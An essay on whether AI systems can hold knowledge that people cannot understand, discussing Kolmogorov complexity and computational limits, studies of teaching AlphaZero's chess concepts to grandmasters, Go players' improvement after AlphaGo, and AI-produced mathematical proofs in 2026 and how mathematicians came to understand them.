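The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, among others, found an exact measure of how far something can be compressed. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A program of only a few characters can print "01" 500 times, though the output is 1,000 digits long. A record of 1,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

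By this measure, the endgame tables and the Pythagorean proof are very simple. The rules of chess and a program that works backwards from checkmate are tiny compared with the 18.4 terabytes of tables. But the program takes months to run, and you can't learn from its code why White's king has to go to e6. The formula in Deutsch's example of the planets also gives no explanation.

So a low Kolmogorov complexity doesn't mean that people have an explanation. What they want is a short argument that they can follow.

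Sometimes there is an explanation, but it is easy to miss. Suppose you cut two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard and try to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. A computer could try every arrangement and report that none works. But each domino covers one black square and one white square, and the missing corners were the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. This explains why every attempt fails, and the same argument works for larger boards.

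Perhaps somebody will find an idea like this for the Pythagorean triples problem. Heule and colleagues don't know whether a human-readable proof exists or whether the huge case analysis is the best there is.

Some true statements certainly have no short proof. Suppose a formula could take the length of any provable statement and give a maximum length for its shortest proof. A computer could then determine whether any statement had a proof by trying every possible proof up to that length. Logicians have shown that no program can do this for ordinary mathematics, so no such formula exists. Even the shortest proofs of some fairly short statements must therefore be too long for anyone to write out. New axioms can make some of these proofs much shorter, but the same argument applies to the new system.

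If 7,825 has no shorter explanation, Deutsch can say there is nothing more to understand. The machine doesn't have an explanation that people lack, and people understand how it got the answer. This is a good answer to Rees, because nobody is in the position of the chimpanzee.

A critic can reply that important truths may also be of this kind. Engineers already use SAT solvers to check chip designs. If the only proof that a chip never makes a certain error were a 200-terabyte case analysis, the engineers could check the proof and rely on the chip, but they might have no idea which changes to the design would be safe. It would be odd to say that the question wasn't worth understanding just because the answer was long.

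Deutsch could accept this and still hold that people can understand every explanation. But then the claim that the world is explicable can't mean that every important fact has an explanation short enough for someone to learn. A machine could know far more of the facts that lack such an explanation, though it wouldn't understand them any better than people do.

### What nobody has time to compute

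Some computations take too long even for machines, as Deutsch conceded to Patel. In his example, a travelling salesman must visit several cities and return home by the shortest route. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, and a computer that checked a billion a second would take about two years. With 30 cities, it would take about 10,000 times the age of the universe.

A better method can take far less time. In the early 1960s, Bellman and others found a method that reuses the best routes through smaller sets of cities and takes roughly *n*² × 2ⁿ steps for *n* cities. At a billion steps a second, 30 cities would take about a quarter of an hour, but 100 would still take far longer than the age of the universe. Other methods have solved particular problems with tens of thousands of cities, but nobody has found a method that is fast for all of them or proved that none exists.

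Deutsch leaves time and memory out of his account of universality, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that they matter to philosophy. Computational complexity is the study of how much time, memory and other resources it takes to solve problems.

One of his topics is logical omniscience, the assumption in many philosophical models of knowledge that anyone who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. Under this assumption, a child who had just learned the rules of chess would know how to win in 262 moves. The child doesn't know this, only because working it out takes too much computation.

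Deutsch could accept all of this, but Aaronson's approach is more useful for judging what people can reach in practice, especially for problems that are feasible for a machine and hopeless for a person. If each processor in the Pythagorean computation did a billion steps a second, a person doing one step a second would need about four billion years to repeat it.

### Proofs that nobody could write down

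In *Machines, Logic and Quantum Physics*, Deutsch, Artur Ekert and Rossella Lupacchini go further, arguing that a quantum computer could prove a theorem by a method that no person or machine could ever check step by step. Printed out as a conventional proof, the steps would fill the observable universe many times over.

A proof is usually defined as a list of statements, each either an axiom or a consequence of earlier ones. A quantum computer can reach its answer through interference between an enormous number of computations. Measuring them along the way would destroy the interference, so the machine can't keep a full record of them. Deutsch and his colleagues conclude that a proof should be defined as the process of computation itself rather than a record of it.

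In "Machines, Logic and Quantum Physics", David Deutsch, Artur Ekert and Rossella Lupacchini think that physics determines which processes are available. Their example is an operation that, when performed twice, turns true into false and false into true. No operation in ordinary logic does this, but a half-silvered mirror effectively does it to a single photon. They say that logicians are entitled to use the operation because something in nature performs it.

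Tymoczko worried that computers had made mathematical knowledge depend on a physical machine. Deutsch thinks it has always depended on physical things, because a mathematician's brain and pencil are physical too, and we trust them partly because of what we know about how they work.

A written proof still differs from a process that has finished, because other people can examine the proof later, as Heawood did with Kempe's. Even in the 200-terabyte proof, a sceptic can pick out any step and test it.

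Even without the steps, people may still be able to check the answer. If a quantum computer finds the factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them. For harder cases, the computer scientist Urmila Mahadev showed in 2018 how an ordinary computer could test a quantum computer's answer by sending it queries, provided that a certain mathematical problem is too hard for quantum computers. The person running the test would have good reason to believe the theorem without having a proof to read.

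## Teaching AlphaZero's chess ideas to grandmasters

Chess has something like 10⁴⁰ legal positions, so nobody will ever build an endgame table for the whole game. A program that plays from the opening has to judge positions that are new to it, so it needs knowledge more general than a list of answers, and grandmasters might be able to learn some of that knowledge.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess from the rules alone. It combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves in a given position and estimates who is winning. The search tries out those moves and the likely replies, then picks the move that turns out best. At first the network's suggestions were random. AlphaZero then played against itself, and training adjusted the network to suggest the moves the search had chosen and to predict who would win. As the network improved, so did the search,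 which produced better games to learn from. According to Google DeepMind (2026), AlphaZero mastered chess within hours and beat the best specialized programs of the time.

People learn chess mostly from other people's games and from principles such as the rule that a queen is worth nine pawns and a knight or bishop about three. AlphaZero was trained without human games, so it could easily have developed ideas that go against those principles.

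*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts also appeared in AlphaZero's network as it trained. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent in the deeper layers. The deeper layers might hold ideas that people lack, or the same ideas in a form that is harder to detect.

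### Finding ideas inside the network

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero had and human players didn't, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

The researchers started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating, so it would score about 61 percent against the weaker one. Where the two disagreed, the stronger version had probably learned something late in training.

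In each position, AlphaZero's search finds a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Every position along these lines makes the network's artificial neurons more or less active. One of the layers that the team studied has 16,384 neurons, so each position produces a list of 16,384 numbers there. The team looked for a set of weights, one for each neuron, that gave the preferred line a higher total than the rejected ones:

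**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

Here **z**⁺ is the list of activities for a position in the preferred line, **z**⁻ is the list for the matching position in a rejected line, and **v** is the list of weights. To calculate **v** · **z**, you multiply each activity by its weight and add up the results. In a made-up network with three neurons, the preferred line might produce activities of 2, 1 and 5, and the rejected line 2, 4 and 1. Weights of 0, 0 and 1 would give the preferred line a total of 5 and the rejected line a total of 1. If a plan worked by preventing something, the inequality was reversed.

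The team also kept the weights as small as possible, so that most of them were zero. They call the resulting list of weights a concept. It is a direction in a space with 16,384 dimensions, and a chess player couldn't read it.

Many of these directions were useless because they matched ideas players already had or applied to only one position, so the team filtered them twice.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher less than 20 percent of the time in positions that illustrated the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. Fifty passes through a small set of examples of the concept improved the student's play in such positions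 as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

The second filter tested for novelty. The team tried to rebuild each direction from the patterns of activity that AlphaZero's games produce in the network, and then from those that grandmasters' games produce. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better match. This removed 27.1 percent of the directions that had passed the first filter. Fewer than 20 of every 1,000 directions would survive both filters.

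The patterns from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent ways in that layer, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games, which gave some reason to expect that new ideas would pass the novelty filter. But a concept can pass without being new to every human player, because it only has to fit AlphaZero's games better than it fits the sample of human games.

### Four players and thirteen concepts

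Schut and colleagues turned the surviving concepts into puzzles. They looked for positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line scored higher on a concept than a rejected line, and counted AlphaZero's move as the solution.

All four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, they tried to solve four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's moves and its predicted continuations. In the third, they tried four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

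| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |

(The published table has 7 of 15 for the fourth player's second score, but only 16 fits the reported gain.)

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 52. They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The puzzles in the last phase were new, so they couldn't have improved by remembering the answers.

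### Giving up a queen for a pawn move

In one puzzle, a grandmaster playing White moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 instead, inviting Black to attack it by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. This gives the same position as the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that Black has a pawn on h6.

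That pawn matters a few moves later. Black castles, and White's knight captures on d4. Black recaptures with a pawn, and White's queen takes the pawn. Black's knight moves to g4, White captures it, and Black's bishop takes the queen. White then takes the bishop. White has given up a queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six, without getting an immediate attack. But White is better because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king exposed, and would be lost without that pawn move.

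This is a fairly good explanation in Deutsch's sense. It gives a reason for the bishop's detour that is hard to vary, since the sacrifice fails if the pawn stays on its starting square. But Schut and colleagues, not AlphaZero, wrote the explanation, by working out what AlphaZero's moves were for.

They had much more trouble explaining the concept that this puzzle and others were supposed to share. They describe it as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of the pieces, which would cover a great deal of good chess. They admit that it may not be clear what the examples have in common.

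Even so, the player who studied this concept went from none out of four to two out of four. In another puzzle for the concept, AlphaZero's plan includes a pawn sacrifice on the side of the board where its own king stands. After seeing the plan, the grandmaster could explain why it starts with a quiet queen move, which keeps a black knight out of e4, protects f4 and prepares the pawn push, but called the push "not natural". So players could explain individual moves, but nobody had a good statement of the general idea. The players may have picked up a rule of thumb, like the one Deutsch has for conjuring tricks.

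### How much the experiment proves

Schut and colleagues call their experiment a proof of concept. With only four players, a few unusually easy puzzles could change the result considerably. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small if it is an ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts. Eight gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85 would give a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published standard error implies.

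The study also had no control group, such as grandmasters who spent the middle phase studying ordinary puzzles or random positions from AlphaZero's games. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the players learned particular concepts or just learned to look for strange moves. The researchers raise the second possibility, but they think players this strong already look for strange moves. The player who started with no correct answers also gained the most, and the one who started with the most gained the least, as you would expect if luck affected the first scores.

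The players' expertise also limits how widely the result applies. If a world champion needs AlphaZero's full analysis to go from a quarter of the answers correct to nearly half, a club player might learn nothing from the same puzzles.

The first filter matters most for whether machines can hold knowledge that people can't reach. It kept only concepts that a network could learn from a few examples, so the experiment can't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas are unteachable. The 97.6 percent it rejected included ideas that players already knew and accidents of a single position, so that figure doesn't measure unteachable ideas. The team also looked only for ideas that correspond to a single direction, and AlphaZero may store others in more complicated ways. The eight successes show that some of its unfamiliar ideas are probably within human reach, but they provide very little evidence about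 the rest.

The first version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), appeared almost six years after AlphaZero had learned chess, which took it only hours. Most of that delay was probably due more to when researchers took up the question than to how hard the ideas were. Outsiders couldn't easily have done the study sooner, because AlphaZero's code is proprietary.

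### Go players after AlphaGo

The board game Go provides evidence from far more players. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol. Strong Go programs became freely available in 2017.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. The study used the program KataGo to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was after each move than it would have been after KataGo's choice. If KataGo's move gave a 55 percent chance and the player's gave 52 percent, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

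The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game. Before the rise, the first new move in a game was typically about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards it was only about 0.1 points worse, because new moves had improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6.

A before-and-after comparison can't establish that AI caused the improvement, but a different study by Shin and colleagues used something close to a control group. According to *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), professionals serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did.

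### Did they understand or memorize?

The professionals could have improved just by memorizing what the programs played. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the 40 percent or so of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The other moves had improved too.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99 percent of games have left every earlier sequence in the records, so players can't be repeating a memorized game. These moves had also improved.
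- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice. These were better than before as well.
- They removed new moves that matched KataGo's first choice. Players were still leaving known sequences earlier.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the records, dated just before the programs arrived, so that a copied move would no longer count as new. This made hardly any difference.

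These tests make pure memorization unlikely, though none is conclusive. For example, a player who copied KataGo's second choice would still count as disagreeing with it. But the players had become better in unfamiliar positions, where memorized sequences don't help, so they had learned something general.

The players may still not have learned an explanation. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) analysed 749,190 Go moves and found the largest gains early in the game, when players are least certain what to do. Players made fewer and smaller errors and matched the program's suggestions more often, and younger players improved more. People who had absorbed good habits without knowing the reasons for them could have improved in the same ways.

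Players' own accounts suggest that this is part of what happened. A forum post by towforce (2026), *Article*, quotes MIT Technology Review as reporting that even top players don't understand all of AI's moves. One player says that AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension" and that she learns from it more by gut feeling than by reasoning. Lee Sedol, now retired, compares how people now play to copying from an answer key. A commenter on the online essay *how go players disempower themselves to ai* describes chess players who memorize long computer lines and flounder as soon as the game leaves them.

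Matching a program's move is poor evidence that a player got the move from it. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, matches AI's choice more than 37 percent of the time. But professionals in Shin and colleagues' records matched KataGo about 40 percent of the time, and most of those records date from before the programs existed. The two figures may not use the same method.

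### The gap in strength

Human players have improved but are still much weaker than the machines. In 2024, Bilalić and colleagues gave the chess program Stockfish 16 an Elo rating of more than 3,550, compared with 2,851 for Magnus Carlsen, the best human player. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 700 points lower should score about two points in 100 games, counting a draw as half a point. Bilalić and colleagues expect Carlsen to beat Stockfish in about one game in 1,000.

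According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025), no human has had a Go rating above 3,900. AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned entirely by playing itself, reached 5,185. These figures are rough, since ratings that high come from programs playing each other. Live in the Future gives Shin Jin-seo a rating of 3,697, 157 points above Lee Sedol's in 2016. Even if AI caused that whole gain, it is small compared with the gap of well over 1,000 points between AlphaGo Zero and the best humans.

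The machines also keep improving. Ke Jie, then the world's top Go player, lost 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) quotes him as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go." A few months later, AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten him.

Chess players seem to have gained less from neural networks than Go players did. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million moves from games involving each year's top 20 players, top 20 juniors and top 20 seniors from 1985 to 2021. The top players improved fairly steadily as chess programs improved, with no jump when programs like AlphaZero appeared. From 2018, Carlsen sacrificed pieces more often for long-term advantages, and in 2019 he called AlphaZero his "hero". Between July 2018 and October 2020 he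 played 125 games without losing. But the measured quality of his moves in 2018 and 2019 was slightly below his peak in the early 2010s.

This doesn't necessarily mean AlphaZero's ideas were too hard. Chess programs had been stronger than any human since the mid-2000s, and Bilalić and colleagues estimate that neural networks added fewer than 30 points. In Go, the best program before AlphaGo had been about 2,000 points weaker than the best human, so AlphaGo gave professionals their first strong program to learn from. Matching Stockfish's choices may also be a poor measure of new ideas, because they can win games by confusing a human opponent.

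### Playing worse and understanding less

These results give Deutsch's argument some support. Researchers looked for unfamiliar ideas in AlphaZero and found some that grandmasters could apparently learn, and the players could explain the purpose of many of the moves. They understood more of AlphaZero's chess than a chimpanzee would understand of physics from watching a physicist work.

He could add that playing strength isn't the same as understanding. Someone who understands multiplication will still lose a race against a pocket calculator. Much of a chess program's advantage comes from speed and memory, since it can examine enormous numbers of positions without getting tired. Grandmasters who lose to Stockfish can often see afterwards why they lost.

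But speed doesn't explain everything. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero experiment weren't playing against a tournament clock. The researchers expected them to analyse each position in great depth, and even after studying AlphaZero's moves they missed more than half of the new puzzles. No one knows, either, how much of AlphaZero's strength consists of ideas that a person could state. Some of it may be like the king move to e6 in the 262-move endgame, which wins although no one has managed to explain why.

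Schut and colleagues gave the players a fixed amount of time, and think that unlimited time could lead to deeper insights. They also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies. That would test whether players can tell when an idea stops working, which the three phases didn't test. A player who had grasped the queen sacrifice, for example, should be able to say that it loses if Black's pawn is still on h7.

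## AI proofs that mathematicians came to understand in 2026

AlphaZero plays moves without giving reasons, but a proof consists of reasons, so people can read one written by an AI system and see whether they learn anything. They had several good opportunities to do this in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about distances. In July, a mathematician using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuted the Jacobian conjecture, and in October, OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

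### Points exactly one unit apart

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős noticed that a grid does better if you count a longer distance. Two grid points are √65 apart if one is 8 steps across and 1 up from the other, or 7 across and 4 up. Each point well inside the grid has 16 others at that distance, counting every direction. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 gives about 8*n* pairs.

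The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each new prime of this kind doubles the number of directions, but it also lengthens the distance, so the grid has to be larger. The number of pairs grows like *n* to a power slightly above 1, and the power falls back towards 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the power from falling towards 1.

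On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose models had found arrangements that do. For infinitely many values of *n*, they have at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Each grid point can stand for a number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. These numbers, the Gaussian integers, are one of many systems that extend the whole numbers. Erdős used more and more primes within this system. The model instead kept the same primes and used larger and larger systems, in which each prime splits into more and more factors and so gives more directions. The larger systems need more than two dimensions, so the last step of the proof flattens part of each one onto the plane.

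Nine mathematicians checked the proof and, alongside its announcement, published a shorter version with commentary, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They probably needed a few weeks at most, since Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, had listed the problem among Erdős's top ten on 16 April and was surprised when it was solved a month later. Their argument takes a few pages and assumes a semester or two of graduate number theory.

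They also simplified it. The model had controlled how many different primes split, and Sawin saw that one prime was enough. (The simplest version has a price, since its exponent is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1.)

The proof needed hardly any new concepts. Number theorists had known for decades that suitable systems exist, and the main novelty was to let them grow. Sawin explains that people missed this because any single system gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so trying a few would not reveal that a growing sequence does better. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had looked for a counterexample in systems of limited size. He had thought of letting them grow, but found the idea too intimidating to pursue.

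Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. This resembles Kolmogorov complexity, with an expert in place of the computer. For this proof, his first hint would be to look for a counterexample. That hint takes one bit to write down, but it counts for more than that because almost everyone believed Erdős was right. Sawin supplied a later hint, which is to let the systems grow but keep the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short. If so, experts had little to learn from the model because they already knew the rest.

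Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the model's proof, but nobody had a reason to bring them together.

### A counterexample that fits in three lines

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns another list, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It is invertible if you can always recover the input from the output. It is locally invertible if you can recover the input once you know roughly where it was. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is that every polynomial map that is locally invertible everywhere is invertible. Cook (2026) says in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* that the conjecture is false.

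Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the counterexample on X on 19 July. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his post. The map turns three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into three others:

- *F*₁ = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *F*₂ = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- *F*₃ = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Checking the map means confirming that its Jacobian, a determinant made from its derivatives, is a nonzero constant and that two different inputs give the same output. The Jacobian is −2, so the map is locally invertible. Three inputs, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, for example, *F*₃ is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

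A student could do all of this in an afternoon. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verify the counterexample in the proof assistant Isabelle and note that checks in Lean, another proof assistant, appeared on the day it was announced.

None of this explains why such a map exists. The mathematician Terence Tao took up that question in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, posted on his blog What's new on 21 July 2026. He writes that the formula looks like a "massive miracle". The map has degree seven, so its Jacobian could have degree 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all except the constant must be zero. That makes 1,329 conditions (the post gives 1,299, apparently a slip), but the three parts of the map have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each,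 so nobody would expect to find a solution by trying formulas.

### Why three points land in the same place

Tao explains the map as multiplication in disguise. Take a linear polynomial and a quadratic one:

*L* = *as* + *bt*  and  *Q* = *cs*² + *dst* + *et*²

Their product is a cubic with the coefficients *ac*, *ad* + *bc*, *ae* + *bd* and *be*. A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors, and any of them could be *L*. Three different pairs of *L* and *Q* therefore give the same cubic, so multiplication isn't invertible.

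But it can be locally invertible. If the root of *L* differs from both roots of *Q*, a small change to the polynomials moves each root only slightly, so you can still tell which root of the cubic belongs to *L* if you know roughly where it was.

One ambiguity remains, because doubling *L* and halving *Q* leaves the product unchanged. Tao removes it by requiring that

*a*²*e* − *abd* + *cb*² = 1

The expression on the left, called the resultant, is zero exactly when *L* and *Q* share a root, so this condition also ensures that they have no root in common.

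The conjecture is about maps from ordinary space to itself, though, and the pairs (*L*, *Q*) that meet this condition form a curved four-dimensional set that no choice of coordinates turns into ordinary space. So Tao takes a three-dimensional slice by also requiring *ad* + *bc* = 1. Where *a* isn't zero, the two equations determine *d* and *e* from *a*, *b* and *c*, which are free. Where *a* is zero, the equations reduce to *cb*² = 1 and *bc* = 1, so *b* and *c* must be 1, while *d* and *e* are free. These pieces fit together smoothly, and Tao gives polynomial formulas that turn the whole slice into ordinary three-dimensional space. In those coordinates, multiplication becomes Alpöge's map, up to trivial changes.

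Working backwards through the formulas, the three points from the check turn out to be the three ways of splitting the cubic *s*²*t* − *t*³/4, which is *t*(*s* − *t*/2)(*s* + *t*/2):

| Input to the map | *L* | *Q* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, −1/4) | *t* | *s*² − *t*²/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | *s* − *t*/2 | *st* + *t*²/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −*s* − *t*/2 | −*st* + *t*²/2 |

Anyone who checks the counterexample can see that three inputs give the same output, but Tao's explanation also shows why there are three and why inputs close to each other give different outputs.

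Up to symmetry there are three kinds of slice, and only one of them turns into ordinary space. Tao can confirm this by calculation, but says he still lacks a fully satisfactory geometric reason for it.

People also quickly built on the idea. According to *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026), a mathematician named Gallagher published a general construction the day after the announcement. For every *d* from three up, it gives a map in which a typical output has *d* inputs. That paper, from August, also adds new families of counterexamples. In September, *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) started from a simplified version of Alpöge's third polynomial and looked for two others to go with it. The two-dimensional case was still open in November, according to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets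 of Keller maps* (2026).

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, extended to complex values of *s* where the sum does not converge. Its zeros determine how far the prime numbers deviate from their average spacing. Cook (2026), in *Consequences of progress toward the Riemann Hypothesis*, states the full hypothesis as the claim that every zero whose real part lies between 0 and 1 has real part exactly ½. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that these real parts are all below some fixed number *B* less than 1. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a region that narrows as the imaginary part of *s* grows.

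OpenAI's proof gives *B* = 7/8. There are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰, and the proof implies that the standard estimate of that number is off by at most roughly 10³⁵. The full hypothesis would lower that limit to roughly 10²⁰.

The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis was one of 377 results that OpenAI announced on 6 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told the magazine that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from this weaker version. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers says the proof would have won a human an instant Fields Medal.

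Liu (2026), in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, summarizes how it works. The proof estimates the same average in two ways. The average comes from the cubic theta function, which number theorists already knew well. A direct estimate shows that the average is small. A second calculation expresses it through the reciprocal of a close relative of the zeta function, and a reciprocal becomes infinite where the function is zero. A zero too far to the right would make the average larger than the direct estimate allows, so there can't be one. Comparing the two calculations gives

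*B* = 11/12 − ℓ/4

where ℓ measures the size of some extra prime factors that the proof builds into the average. Without them *B* is 11/12, and ℓ = 1/6 gives 7/8. Other steps of the argument limit how large ℓ can be. Liu found room for a slightly larger value, which lowers *B* to about 0.87496.

The proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that one would. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, who developed some of the proof's tools with Radziwiłł for a different problem, told Quanta Magazine that it was "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

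OpenAI had also checked the 7/8 result in Lean. Liu's summary is dated 10 October, four days after the release, and by 19 October Quanta had reported that human experts had unpacked the proof. On 23 October, in Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, Dunn said he believed that OpenAI's companion paper, which proves the 11/12 bound, was correct. But he and others were still trying to understand "what makes the model's arguments work".

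The follow-up papers are harder to interpret than those on the Jacobian conjecture, because AI systems did much of the work. Liu used one model to help with drafting and to look for better bounds, and another to audit the result. Thorner's *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (2026) covers a much wider class of functions with the weaker bound 1 − 1/6000, but a system called AxiomProver generated the proofs. These papers show that the ideas extend to new questions, but not that a person could have extended them alone.

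*Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)* (Ji, 2026) looks more like a digestion of OpenAI's proof. Ji proves a much weaker bound, 599/600, to get what Ji calls a "shorter, more readable proof". It uses the Gaussian integers instead of the less familiar system in OpenAI's proof, and takes some estimates directly from existing papers.

### Links, mountains and long chains

Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics videos 3Blue1Brown, has a useful way of sorting such results. Patel asked him on his podcast, in *Grant Sanderson*, whether people would understand an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He said it would depend on which of three forms the proof took:

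- **A link between known fields.** Sanderson calls this a lightning bolt. His example is Erdős problem 1196, about certain sets of whole numbers, which an AI system solved with an idea from probability theory. Once experts heard the idea, they could work out the rest.
- **A new body of theory.** He compares this to building a mountain. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed two mountains, the theories of elliptic curves and of modular forms, before anyone could connect them.
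- **A very long chain of reasoning.** It contains no new theory and no surprising connection, just step after step, perhaps for thousands of pages.

A proof that links two areas of mathematics is the easiest to follow because the reader already knows at least one of them and can learn the other from textbooks. The AI system has to explain only the connection. If a proof relies on a new theory, people have to learn the theory first. Sanderson mentions a Japanese mathematician's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which took other experts years to make sense of and is probably wrong. A long chain of reasoning may need no new theory, but somebody has to find a shorter version, if there is one.

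The unit distance proof clearly links number theory to geometry. The quasi-Riemann proof is also mostly a link, but a much longer one. Liu's summary alone is about 30 pages long. The Jacobian counterexample is harder to describe as a link, because Alpöge announced a formula without an argument. Later explanations linked the formula to multiplying polynomials, using mathematics that is well over a century old.

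None of the three proofs created a new branch of mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics". So we can't learn from these results how people would cope with a theory that a machine had built from scratch, which would be closest to what Harris's machine produces.

### AI systems as explainers of their own results

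The unit distance model produced a fairly clear explanation of its work. Arul Shankar, another of the nine mathematicians, found the proof well written and very "human", although people at OpenAI had polished the text using its coding tool Codex. The model's recorded reasoning also contains a motive for the main idea: the best arrangements might need number systems of enormous degree, and this might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

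The model supplied a reason why the conjecture fails, and people learned it by reading. This counts against the view that a tool can supply only answers and non-explanatory knowledge, even though, as Deutsch could reply, people had already written down nearly all the ingredients and OpenAI chose the problem.

The explanation had faults that a good human author would probably have avoided. Alon and colleagues call part of the argument "unnecessarily subtle". They also couldn't tell why the model had chosen one type of number system over a simpler one, since its recorded reasoning mentions only possible "nuisances". Wood complains that the model didn't cite closely related work, which makes it harder for readers to see where the ideas came from.

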